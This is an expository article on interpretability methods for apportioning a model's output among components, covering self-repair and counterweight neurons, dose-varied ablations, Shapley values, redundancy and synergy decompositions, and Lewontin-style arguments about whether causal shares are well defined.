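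Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of the verdict.

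Let a core neuron have the activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. With m for the midpoint of the two and Δ for a′ − a, they define the dose λ by

activation = m − λΔ/2, or equivalently λ = 2(m − activation)/Δ

At a dose of +1, the neuron has its normal value. At −1 it has its partner's value, and at 0 it has the midpoint of the two, which favors neither verdict.

Any ablation that writes in a value therefore has a dose. For A in the invented network, the midpoint is 2 and Δ is −4, so setting A to 0 is a dose of −1. Mean ablation is a dose of 0 if half the reference prompts carry the signal and +0.8 if 90% do, which is one reason the same component received such different shares earlier. Resampling from the half-and-half set gives a dose of +1 or −1 with equal probability.

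In real models the dose also varies from prompt to prompt. The formula divides by Δ, so the dose can be huge for a pair of prompts on which the neuron hardly differs. Mean ablation reached a dose of 5.1 in one case. For the two Name Movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, mean ablation had a median dose of about 0, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later neurons and attention directions. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had moved the core by the same dose in the opposite direction, and recorded how far the score fell. A component that supports the verdict has a positive contribution, and one that works against it has a negative contribution. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line between doses of −1 and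 +1:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and the slope γ is how strongly it depends on that signal. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, because it supports the right verdict more as the core weakens. A component with a positive γ passes the core's signal on and is called a relay.

Before running any doses, the researchers selected components whose weights write words related to truth or falsity. For each of the 81 that came after a core neuron, they fitted a line to its responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. When the researchers tested the lines at +½ and −½, the typical error was 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of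 the variance, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the responses leveled off and the linear relationship no longer held.

The strongest counterweights give direct evidence that some neurons oppose the core even before it is changed. In the intact model, one Qwen neuron contributed −5.7, summed over both kinds of statement. As the dose fell, this contribution rose until it was positive. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Both results can be right, because replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector, whereas deleting a head does.

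They also compared the direction each core neuron writes in with the directions that later components read. Closer alignment went with steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). This makes it less likely that the slopes are artifacts of the intervention, though alignment doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. Alignment also correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it does with the slope.

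### Would the test notice a threshold?

The 68 components in the "68 of 81" figure passed a test of whether the slope was zero, not a test of linearity. The invented network shows why this matters. B responds only when A falls below 3, while the eraser E responds to every change in A. The table gives their contributions as Ahmad and colleagues would measure them.

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
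|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of backup B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contribution of eraser E | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Score with B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score with E | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |

The eraser follows the law exactly, with a slope of −3. It crosses zero for the same reason as the neuron in Qwen. At a dose of −1, the core has its partner's value, so the component that normally cancels the core's signal cancels the wrong signal.

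B's response to A has a kink, but a line fitted at +1, 0 and −1 has a slope of −1.5 and explains 83% of the variance at +½ and −½. This is within the range Ahmad and colleagues report for real models. So with enough data B would count as a counterweight, even though it does nothing in the intact network and doesn't respond to a small reduction in A.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say their held-out doses show that the response is smooth but not necessarily linear, and a curve through the same three points predicted the held-out values considerably better. To reassure readers, they report that adding a quadratic term hardly changed the slopes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a quadratic term can barely affect the slope when doses are spaced evenly around zero. They also say their work does not rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and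 switches on only after ablation.

Doses between +½ and +1, which they didn't test, would help. In the invented network, a small reduction in A lowers the output by the full amount of the reduction with B, but by only a quarter of that amount with E. With B, the output has dropped one full point by the time A falls to 3, and reducing A further doesn't lower it any more.

The claim of standing opposition is therefore well supported for components that measurably oppose the verdict in the intact model, but less so for the others. One attention direction in Mistral counts as a counterweight although it supports the right verdict in the intact model and supports it more when the core is weak. The size of the effect also varies greatly. Between doses of +1 and −1, the strongest counterweight's contribution per statement rose by about 2.3 logits in Qwen but by only 0.06 in Llama.

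### Back to the name movers

Most of this evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The exception is a test on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the core was the two Name Movers in layer 9. Of the ten heads in later layers of Wang and colleagues' circuit, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights: five backup heads, the third Name Mover, and head 10.7.

Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. This fits McDougall and colleagues' account of the head, though it suggests a bigger role than the 39% they reported for both negative heads. The measurements aren't equivalent, because McDougall and colleagues counted changes in what each head writes after an ablation, while a slope also includes effects through other heads and comes from a swap with the other name rather than an ablation.

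Head 11.10 at first seemed to violate the law because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues then added head 10.7 to the core and dosed all three heads together. The curve became almost straight, with the variance explained rising from 41% to 97%, and the slope nearly quadrupled. While head 10.7 was free to respond, it had masked most of head 11.10's response.

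Evidence from small heads in a 2019 model and a true-or-false question is limited support for a general theory of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may explain why abilities return after unlearning, or why refusals partly survive when an experimenter removes the direction behind them, but they don't have evidence for either yet.

### Half of the verdict, or a quarter

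Ahmad and colleagues also calculate how much of the verdict the core controls. They add the score on a true statement to the score on its false partner, swap the core neurons' activations between the two, and divide the loss by the original total. In Llama-3-8B, the core is a single neuron, and swapping it lowers the total from 7.78 to 3.67:

core share = (7.78 − 3.67) / 7.78 = 53%

On this scale, a complete swap has a share of 200%. It would not only remove the verdict but also make the model treat each true statement as the false one and vice versa, which turns 7.78 into −7.78. The circuit's share therefore doesn't mean that less than half is left for the rest of the network.

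The usual patching formula divides by the whole distance between the two runs, here 15.56, so the neuron's share is 4.11 / 15.56, or about 26%. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Neurons in core | Total, intact | Total, core swapped | Share of intact total | Share of a complete swap (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% | 26% |
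| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% | 28% |

The lower figure better measures how much of the verdict depends on the neuron's information, because a swap both deletes this information and inserts evidence for the wrong verdict. Setting the Llama neuron to its midpoint would only delete the information. If the score changes linearly with the dose, this would lower the score by about half as much as the swap, or 2.05 points, which is again 26% of 7.78.

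A quarter of a verdict is still a large share for one neuron among hundreds of thousands. Both percentages include later components' responses, so neither is the neuron's direct effect.

### How to look for a backup

Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for measuring its share. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so an important head normally still shows some effect. This would save A, which still costs 1 point. It wouldn't save B, and finding components like B takes a different sequence of tests:

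1. **Compare direct and total effects.** A's are −4 and −1, so something later is offsetting 3 points. Repeating the ablation with the rescaling factor frozen shows how much of this comes from normalization. It also helps to check what the responding component writes in the intact run, because a backup writes little and an eraser writes against the answer.
2. **Search again after the first removal.** With A gone, an ordinary single-component test finds B immediately and gives it a loss of 3 points. Wang and colleagues found their eight backup heads this way.
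3. **Remove the suspects together.** Separately, A and B cost 1 and 0 points. Together they cost 4, and the extra 3 shows that one was covering for the other.
4. **Vary the dose.** Include small reductions as well as complete removal, since these distinguish a standing eraser from a backup with a threshold.

Searching again after removing a component takes far fewer tests than trying every pair. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which make 12,090 pairs, but only 155 components remain to test after one removal. Ahmad and colleagues cite a method by Gong and colleagues, *Conditional co-ablation* (2026), which ranks components by how much more damage their ablation does once the main circuit is gone.

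The search can continue for any number of rounds, but components found later deserve more suspicion. Each removal moves the network's activations further from those it could produce on a real prompt, so a component that responds only in the fifth round may be reacting to the damage in a way unrelated to the task. For this reason, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation and using path patching to change less of the network at a time.

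### The circuit in use and the circuit in reserve

McGrath and colleagues ask whether an output should be attributed to the layer that produced it or to the components that would have compensated for that layer's loss. I think the answer depends on what someone plans to use it for.

An explanation of how the network reached a particular output should credit the circuit in use. In the invented network, that credit is A's direct share of 67%. The experimenter should hold B at its intact value, since B's response to an ablation is not part of how the network produced the output. An eraser is different because it is active in the intact run, so A should get credit only for the part of its contribution that the eraser doesn't remove.

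Predicting what will happen if someone disables the circuit requires letting the rest of the network respond. A's share is then 17%, and B matters a great deal. Suppose that A plans and B is a set of heuristics that reaches the same answer. The 67% figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether planning produced the output. A developer who deletes A to stop the behavior should expect the score to fall only from 6 to 5, and would have to remove B as well to bring it down to 2.

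## Dividing credit among components that interact

Removing one component at a time from the invented network lowers its output of 6 points by 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, a total of only 3. Testing each component alone, with the other two set to 0, gives 4 points for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, a total of 9. The first total is too low and the second too high because A and B can supply the same 3 points. Removing either one leaves those points in place, so the removal test credits them to neither, while testing each alone credits them to both.

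Let a, b and c equal 1 when the matching component is intact and 0 when an experimenter sets it to 0. One formula then gives the score on the clean prompt for every combination:

score = 4a + 3b + 2c − 3ab

One-at-a-time effects would add up to the whole if the score had no product term like −3ab. An AND gate has a positive product term, so its errors are in the opposite direction. Its two inputs' shares add up to 200% when measured by removing each input, and to 0% when measured by testing each input alone.

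An experimenter can make the effects add up to the total by removing components one at a time and crediting each with the further drop in score. Removing A, then B, then C lowers the score by 1, 3 and 2 points. Removing B, then A, then C lowers it by 0, 4 and 2. Both sequences take the score from 6 to 0, so the drops total 6, but A is credited with 1 point if it is removed before B and 4 if it is removed after.

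Biologists faced the same problem when studying damaged brains and deleted genes. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues concluded that damaging one element at a time is inadequate even for simple neuronal systems. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues noted that most perturbation studies still damaged or deleted only one element at a time, often with little visible effect.

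### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are components, and v(S) is the score when only the components in the set S are intact. With n players, component i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

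where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The invented network has eight subsets, with these scores: none 0, A 4, B 3, C 2, AB 4, AC 6, BC 5, ABC 6. Starting from nothing and restoring the components in each possible order gives:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
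|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **1.5** | **2** |
| **Share of 6** | **42%** | **25%** | **33%** |

The formula for the score gives the same result more quickly. Each component keeps its own term, and A and B split the −3 equally, so A gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and B gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

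Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list the four axioms that characterize this division:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the full payoff.
- **Null player:** a player that never changes the payoff, whichever others are present, gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Linearity:** if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two.

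Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula satisfies all four. The shares still depend on v, and the proof doesn't help with choosing it. Efficiency in this form also requires the empty set to score 0, which is often false under mean ablation. For example, if half the reference prompts carry the signal, replacing all three components with their averages leaves 3 points. Dividing the other 3 points among the components gives A 50%, B 17% and C 33%.

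Because of linearity, an experimenter can compute Shapley values on each prompt and average them to get the Shapley values for the average score. Linearity doesn't help when the score itself changes. Any one of the three components is enough for the invented network to pick the right token, so whichever is added first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Averaged over all orders, each component gets a third of the increase, even though removing any single one leaves accuracy unchanged.

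### Credit for a component that writes nothing

B gets a quarter of the credit on a prompt where its output is 0. The argument for giving B credit is that, because B is present, the network loses only 1 point instead of 4 when A is removed. If B got nothing, A would have to get the full 4 points for the shares to add up, and a developer could wrongly infer that the network would lose all 4 without A.

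The objection is that the eight scores contain no information about what B does in the intact network. Consider a second network in which B always writes 3 on the clean prompt and A tops this up to 4:

- B = 3s
- A = s × max(0, 4 − B)
- C = 2s

All eight subsets score the same as before, so the Shapley values are the same too. But when this network is intact, B writes 3 points and A writes 1, whereas A writes 4 in the previous network. The Shapley value gives A 2.5 points in both cases, so it can't show which component produced the output.

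Adding more silent components also changes A's credit, even though the intact network performs the same computation on the clean prompt. Suppose the original network has k backups, each of which responds only if A and the earlier backups are missing. A adds 4 points if it comes before all of them and 1 point otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1 + 3/(k + 1). A gets 4 points with no backups, 2.5 with one, and 1.33 with eight.

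Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, make a similar objection about choosing inputs for a statistical model. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome, yet their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃. Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum, so a variable gets credit only if it adds something in every order.

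In the invented network, the minimum gives A 1 point, B 0 and C 2, which are the losses from removing each component separately. The guarantee for this method holds only if a component that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. An AND gate violates this condition because one input adds nothing by itself but adds the whole output once the other is present. Both inputs would get a minimum of 0 even though the output needs both.

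### Sampling orders in large networks

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced the Shapley value to the study of damaged networks. They called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis and demonstrated it on a model of a neurophysiological system and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off parts of a nervous system. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, later applied this kind of analysis to neurocontrollers, which are networks that control artificial agents.

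The number of subsets doubles with each additional component. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, but GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs have about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Researchers usually sample random orderings of the components instead, restore the components one at a time in each ordering, and average what each one adds. One ordering of the 156 components takes about 156 runs and gives one sample for every component.

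The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the invented network, A adds either 4 points or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 1.5 points. After 100 random orders the standard error is 0.15 points, and reducing it to 0.015 takes 10,000 orders. For GPT-2 small, 10,000 orders would take about 1.6 million runs over the chosen prompts.

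Sampling can be more efficient if the samples are not independent. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe pairing each random order with its reverse. In the invented network, A comes before B in one order of each pair, so a single pair gives the exact values. The result is exact only because the network has no interactions among three or more components.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used sampling to estimate Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern anywhere in an image. They removed filters by fixing each one's output at its mean, and used accuracy as the payoff. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change it.

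They reduced the computation in two ways. When they had ablated so many filters in a given order that the network was nearly useless, they assumed the remaining filters added nothing and skipped those runs. They also stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval showed whether it belonged among the 100 most important. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, and stopping early reduced this to below 10,000 for most filters. Skipping runs cut the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

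The removal results show that the 20 filters Ghorbani and Zou found matter greatly as a group, but not whether the method divided the credit among them correctly, because many other divisions would put the same 20 at the top.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates Shapley values for all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small open language model, on 500 grade-school math problems. It uses a pairwise approximation, which reduces computation by evaluating only single heads and the 247,456 pairs of heads, but can miss effects that need three or more heads. The most important heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 22.

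A random order is equally likely to put a component in any position, so about half the weight in its Shapley value comes from runs with most of the other components ablated. In a real model, these runs are the most likely to produce activations unlike any that occur on a normal prompt. Sampling more orders would not fix this problem.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

The Shapley value gives each input to a two-input AND gate half the credit, and does the same for an OR gate. This hides the difference between inputs that need each other and inputs that can replace each other. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, report three numbers for each component instead. For a component i and a set of others C, let g(i | C) be how much restoring i reduces the loss when the members of C are already intact. Then:

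- unique: Uᵢ = the smallest g(i | C) over all sets C
- redundant: Rᵢ = g(i | nothing) − Uᵢ
- synergistic: Sᵢ = the largest g(i | C) − g(i | nothing)

The three numbers add up to the most that component i contributes in any context. Redundancy measures how much less i can add when others are present than when it is alone, and synergy measures how much more it can add.

If g counts gains in score instead of reductions in loss, the results for the invented network and two gates are:

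| Component | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Either input to an OR gate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either input to an AND gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding up the whole table for A, B and C gives 9 points instead of the correct 6, because the 3 redundant points appear under both A and B. The method therefore describes how components contribute but does not divide the shared points among them.

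Researchers more often describe cooperation by giving each pair of components a single signed score. A positive score supposedly indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues use three-way XOR to show what this can miss. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. They replace any missing input with a coin flip. The output's expected value then stays at ½ until all three inputs are known, so knowing only one or two doesn't help predict it.

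For inputs 1 and 2, the interaction with nothing else known is

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0

One family of pairwise scores, which includes the Shapley–Taylor index, therefore gives every pair 0. Another, which includes the Shapley interaction index, also counts the pair's interaction when the third input is known, which is +½ if the correct output is 1 and −½ if the correct output is 0. Averaging this with the 0 gives +¼ or −¼, so the same mechanism looks synergistic on half the inputs and redundant on the other half.

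The three-part split gives each input 0 unique, 0 redundant and ½ synergistic, because the expected squared error stays at ½ until the last input is added. This correctly identifies the contribution as pure synergy, but it doesn't show how many inputs must be combined, since a two-way XOR gives the same three numbers. A signed score for all three inputs together would also detect the effect, with a value of ±½, so part of the problem is scoring only pairs. Aghilar and colleagues present the result as an exact failure of pairwise scores in this one case, not as proof that they always fail.

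### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the split to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They chose ten heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit and measured the logit difference for every subset, replacing each missing head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They repeated this with five samples of 30 prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor. The gains for six of the ten heads are listed below, in logits.

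| Head | Role | Added alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Heads 9.9 and 10.0 slightly lower the score when they are the only ones of the ten intact, but they raise it by 0.53 and 0.78, respectively, when the most favorable combination of the other heads is also intact. This fits the accepted account of the circuit, in which Name Movers rely on the S-Inhibition Heads.

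The paper's description of these two heads as nearly invisible to activation patching is true only of the version it uses for comparison, which restores one head while the other nine stay ablated. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers in their first search by patching single heads in an otherwise intact model.

Head 9.6 has a unique contribution of −1.21, meaning that restoring it lowers the score by 1.21 in its worst context. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to the head acting as a backup or working against the answer, although they list it as an ordinary Name Mover in their own table. Perhaps it instead copies the wrong name when the heads that normally guide it are missing. Each unique contribution comes from the worst of 512 contexts, so it is much more sensitive than a Shapley value to what the network does in one unusual state.

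The paper computes the interaction between pairs of heads in every context. It reports the largest positive value as synergy and the largest negative value, with its sign reversed, as redundancy. The Induction Head and the S-Inhibition Heads had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. The Induction Head and the Duplicate Token Head had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, which makes sense because both detect the repeated name. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but in this experiment they had more synergy than redundancy. Pairs of Name Movers averaged 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, and pairs of S-Inhibition Heads averaged 0.20 and 0.04.

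### Choosing the players

Some of these results changed when Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads in the circuit. On its own, head 8.6 had added 0.47 logits, but it now added only 0.02, because it was tested without 25 other heads instead of nine. Its synergy rose from 1.35 to 2.57. The average redundancy between S-Inhibition Heads rose from 0.04 to 0.16, slightly above their synergy. A head's contribution therefore depends both on what the head does and on which other components the experimenter includes.

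Combining components before dividing the credit can also change the result. If the invented network has two backups that can each replace the other, A gets 2 points and each backup gets 1. If the experimenter treats the two backups as one component, A gets 2.5 points and the pair gets 1.5. Grouping A with both backups gives the group 4 points and leaves C with 2, so the shared points don't have to be divided. This grouping is useful if the three components do the same job and the experimenter wants to know how much that job contributes. It can't help if A is a planner and the backups are heuristics, because the developer then wants to know how the credit divides between them.

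An experimenter can also divide a component into smaller players. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat an attention head's query, key and value channels as players, with each channel taking its activations from either the clean prompt or the corrupted one. This requires only eight combinations per head. If m is the head's contribution when the listed channels are clean, the query channel's value is

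φ_Q = ⅓[m(Q) − m(none)] + ⅙[m(QK) − m(K)] + ⅙[m(QV) − m(V)] + ⅓[m(QKV) − m(KV)]

They found that queries account for most of the Name Movers' contribution and keys for most of the S-Inhibition Heads' contribution. Here m measures how well the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two answers. The three values are shares of the head's output in that direction, not of the model's final score.

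### Responsibility in an election

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure a cause's importance without dividing a total. Their degree of responsibility applies to an outcome that either happens or doesn't. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on a particular cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Changing one vote would not change the winner, but if five other voters had switched, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. Each voter therefore has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, every voter in the majority is decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

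| Vote | Changing one winning vote | Responsibility of each winning voter | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | No effect | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | Reverses the result | 1 | 1/6 |

The Shapley shares are calculated by counting a missing vote as a vote for the other side, and they add up to 1 in both elections. The responsibilities add up to 11/6 and 6, so they can't serve as percentages of control. But they reflect how close the outcome is to depending on each voter. They also distinguish the two gates, since with both inputs active, each input has a responsibility of ½ in an OR gate and 1 in an AND gate.

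Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case that closely resembles the backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. They give Billy a responsibility of 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. They give Suzy ½ because the outcome would depend on her throw if one thing changed and Billy didn't throw.

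Suzy's responsibility of ½ depends on which hypothetical situations are allowed. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had missed, the bottle would have survived. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so keeping it from hitting would not count as a change, and the formula would give Suzy a responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that one may want to exclude this situation because it contradicts the assumption that Billy's aim is perfect.

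In a network, an experimenter can easily create this situation by setting A to 0 and holding B at 0. The score then falls to 2, so A has a responsibility of 1 for the outcome "the score is at least 4". If B must respond normally, removing A leaves a score of 5. The outcome then depends on A only when C is also removed, so A's responsibility is ½. B's responsibility is 0 in both cases.

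## Whether a causal share is a well-defined quantity

The methods so far give component A different shares of the same 6 points on the same clean prompt. The table below lists the main ones. The last column repeats the measurements on the network with the roles reversed, where B always writes 3 points on the clean prompt and A adds enough to bring the total to 4.

| Method | What it measures | A's share | A's share, roles reversed |
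|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | What A writes to the output | 67% | 17% |
| Zero ablation | Loss without A, with B free to respond | 17% | 17% |
| Resampling, half the reference prompts carry the signal | Average loss when A takes its value from another prompt | 8% | 8% |
| Denoising | Gain from copying A's clean value into the corrupted run | 67% | 17% |
| Shapley value | What A adds, averaged over all orders | 42% | 42% |
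| Removing A together with B | Loss without either | 67% | 67% |

If all six methods estimated one quantity, at least three of them would be wrong. Direct contribution, denoising, and removing A and B together all give 67%, but their agreement doesn't make 67% the true share. With the roles reversed, direct contribution and denoising give 17%, while removing both components still gives 67%. These methods measure different things that happen to be equal in the original network. Removing both components gives one figure for the pair, so it doesn't measure A by itself.

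Some disagreements between methods are errors. Attribution patching also put A's share at 67%, but it was estimating the result of exact noising, which is 17%, so the estimate is wrong. Zero ablation does not estimate direct contribution, so the difference between its 17% and direct contribution's 67% is not an error of this kind.

### One number for each specification

One position is that a share is well defined once the specification is complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the best case for it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "significant" brain activity because it didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper warns of similar false findings in neural networks and proposes that researchers state three things before they explain one: which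 causal questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. An explanation e then has

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. The ordinary faithfulness test is a special case. The candidate explanations are circuits, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and D might be the KL divergence.

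The paper accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once a researcher has fixed these three things, the lowest achievable error is a fact about the network. The effect of overwriting one component is simpler still, because anyone with the same network and specification can compute the same value. On this view, A's shares of 17% and 67% don't conflict, just as a company can earn 17% of an industry's profits and 67% of its revenue.

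### Bricks and mortar

A stricter position is that shares are meaningful only where effects add. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued for it in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), which criticized attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if the first man only prepares mortar for the second to build with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing sensible about who contributed more.

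Suppose the two bricklayers lay 300 and 200 bricks. The first one's share is 60% whether we count his bricks, take him away or let him work alone. But if a network's score is the product of two outputs, P = 3 and Q = 2, each output's share depends on how we measure it. Each has a share of 100% if we measure the score lost by removing it, because all 6 points disappear, and 0% if we measure the score it produces alone. The Shapley value gives each output 50%, whatever the values of P and Q.

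Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6, which would give P a 61% share and Q a 39% share. But these shares depend on the units. If P's output were ten times larger and Q's ten times smaller, the score would still be 6, but P's share would be 190% and Q's would be −90%. The same rescaling is possible in an attention head, where doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves their products unchanged.

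The division works in some physical cases. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), Sober considers a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Newton's law of gravity gives one force and Coulomb's law gives the other, and each force produces its own part of the acceleration. Gravity's contribution therefore equals the difference it makes, because the electrical force would be the same without it. A fails this test because B changes when A is removed. C passes because it writes 2 points, removing it takes away 2 points, and it adds 2 points whatever order the components are added in.

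Someone who insists on additivity could therefore say that the invented network has two well-defined shares, 33% for C and 67% for A and B together, and that there is no fact about how A and B divide the 67%. This is sensible for three components but hard to apply to a real model. All the components of a transformer affect the final rescaling factor, so nearly everything interacts at least weakly, and a strict rule for grouping interacting components would merge the whole model into one group with a share of 100%. A looser rule needs a threshold for ignoring weak interactions. The shares also depend on the score. If we measure the probability of the right token, removing C lowers it by 3% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, and removing A and B together lowers it by 23%, which leaves nearly three quarters of the gap unassigned.

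Geneticists already had a way to avoid dividing a single outcome. Instead of asking how many inches of a person's height come from genes, they divided the variation in height across a population:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Here Y is one person's height and μ is the population average. G is the average height of people with the same genes, E is the average for people in the same environment, GE is the interaction between the two, and e is the remainder. Lewontin objected that the resulting shares depend on which genes and environments are common. Suppose the score is the product of P and Q, and each is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. P and Q each account for 44% of the variance in the score, and their interaction accounts for 11%. If Q is instead 9 or 11, P's share rises to 95% and Q's falls to 4%, although P's distribution is unchanged and Q varies by the same amount.

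He also pointed out that genetic variance can be small either because the genes hardly affect the trait or because everyone in the population has the same ones. Resampling has the same ambiguity. Yavuz's neurons for capital-city questions had a share of about 0% under resampling because their activations hardly varied, not because the model could do without them. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples conflate statistical effects with the measurable factors behind them, which hides how hard it is to get from the effects to the factors. This is less of a problem for networks, because an experimenter can set any activation directly.

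### Reporting the whole pattern

Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The eight scores for the subsets of A, B and C are a table of this kind. They support another position, that no single number is adequate and researchers should report a profile or a range:

| Component | Least it adds | Most it adds | Range of shares |
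|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 17–67% |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0–50% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 33% |

The ranges show that C's share is safe to quote without further explanation and that A's and B's are not. A single number for each component would not show this. Reporting ranges also removes the need to decide whether effects add, because when they do, the range is a single value.

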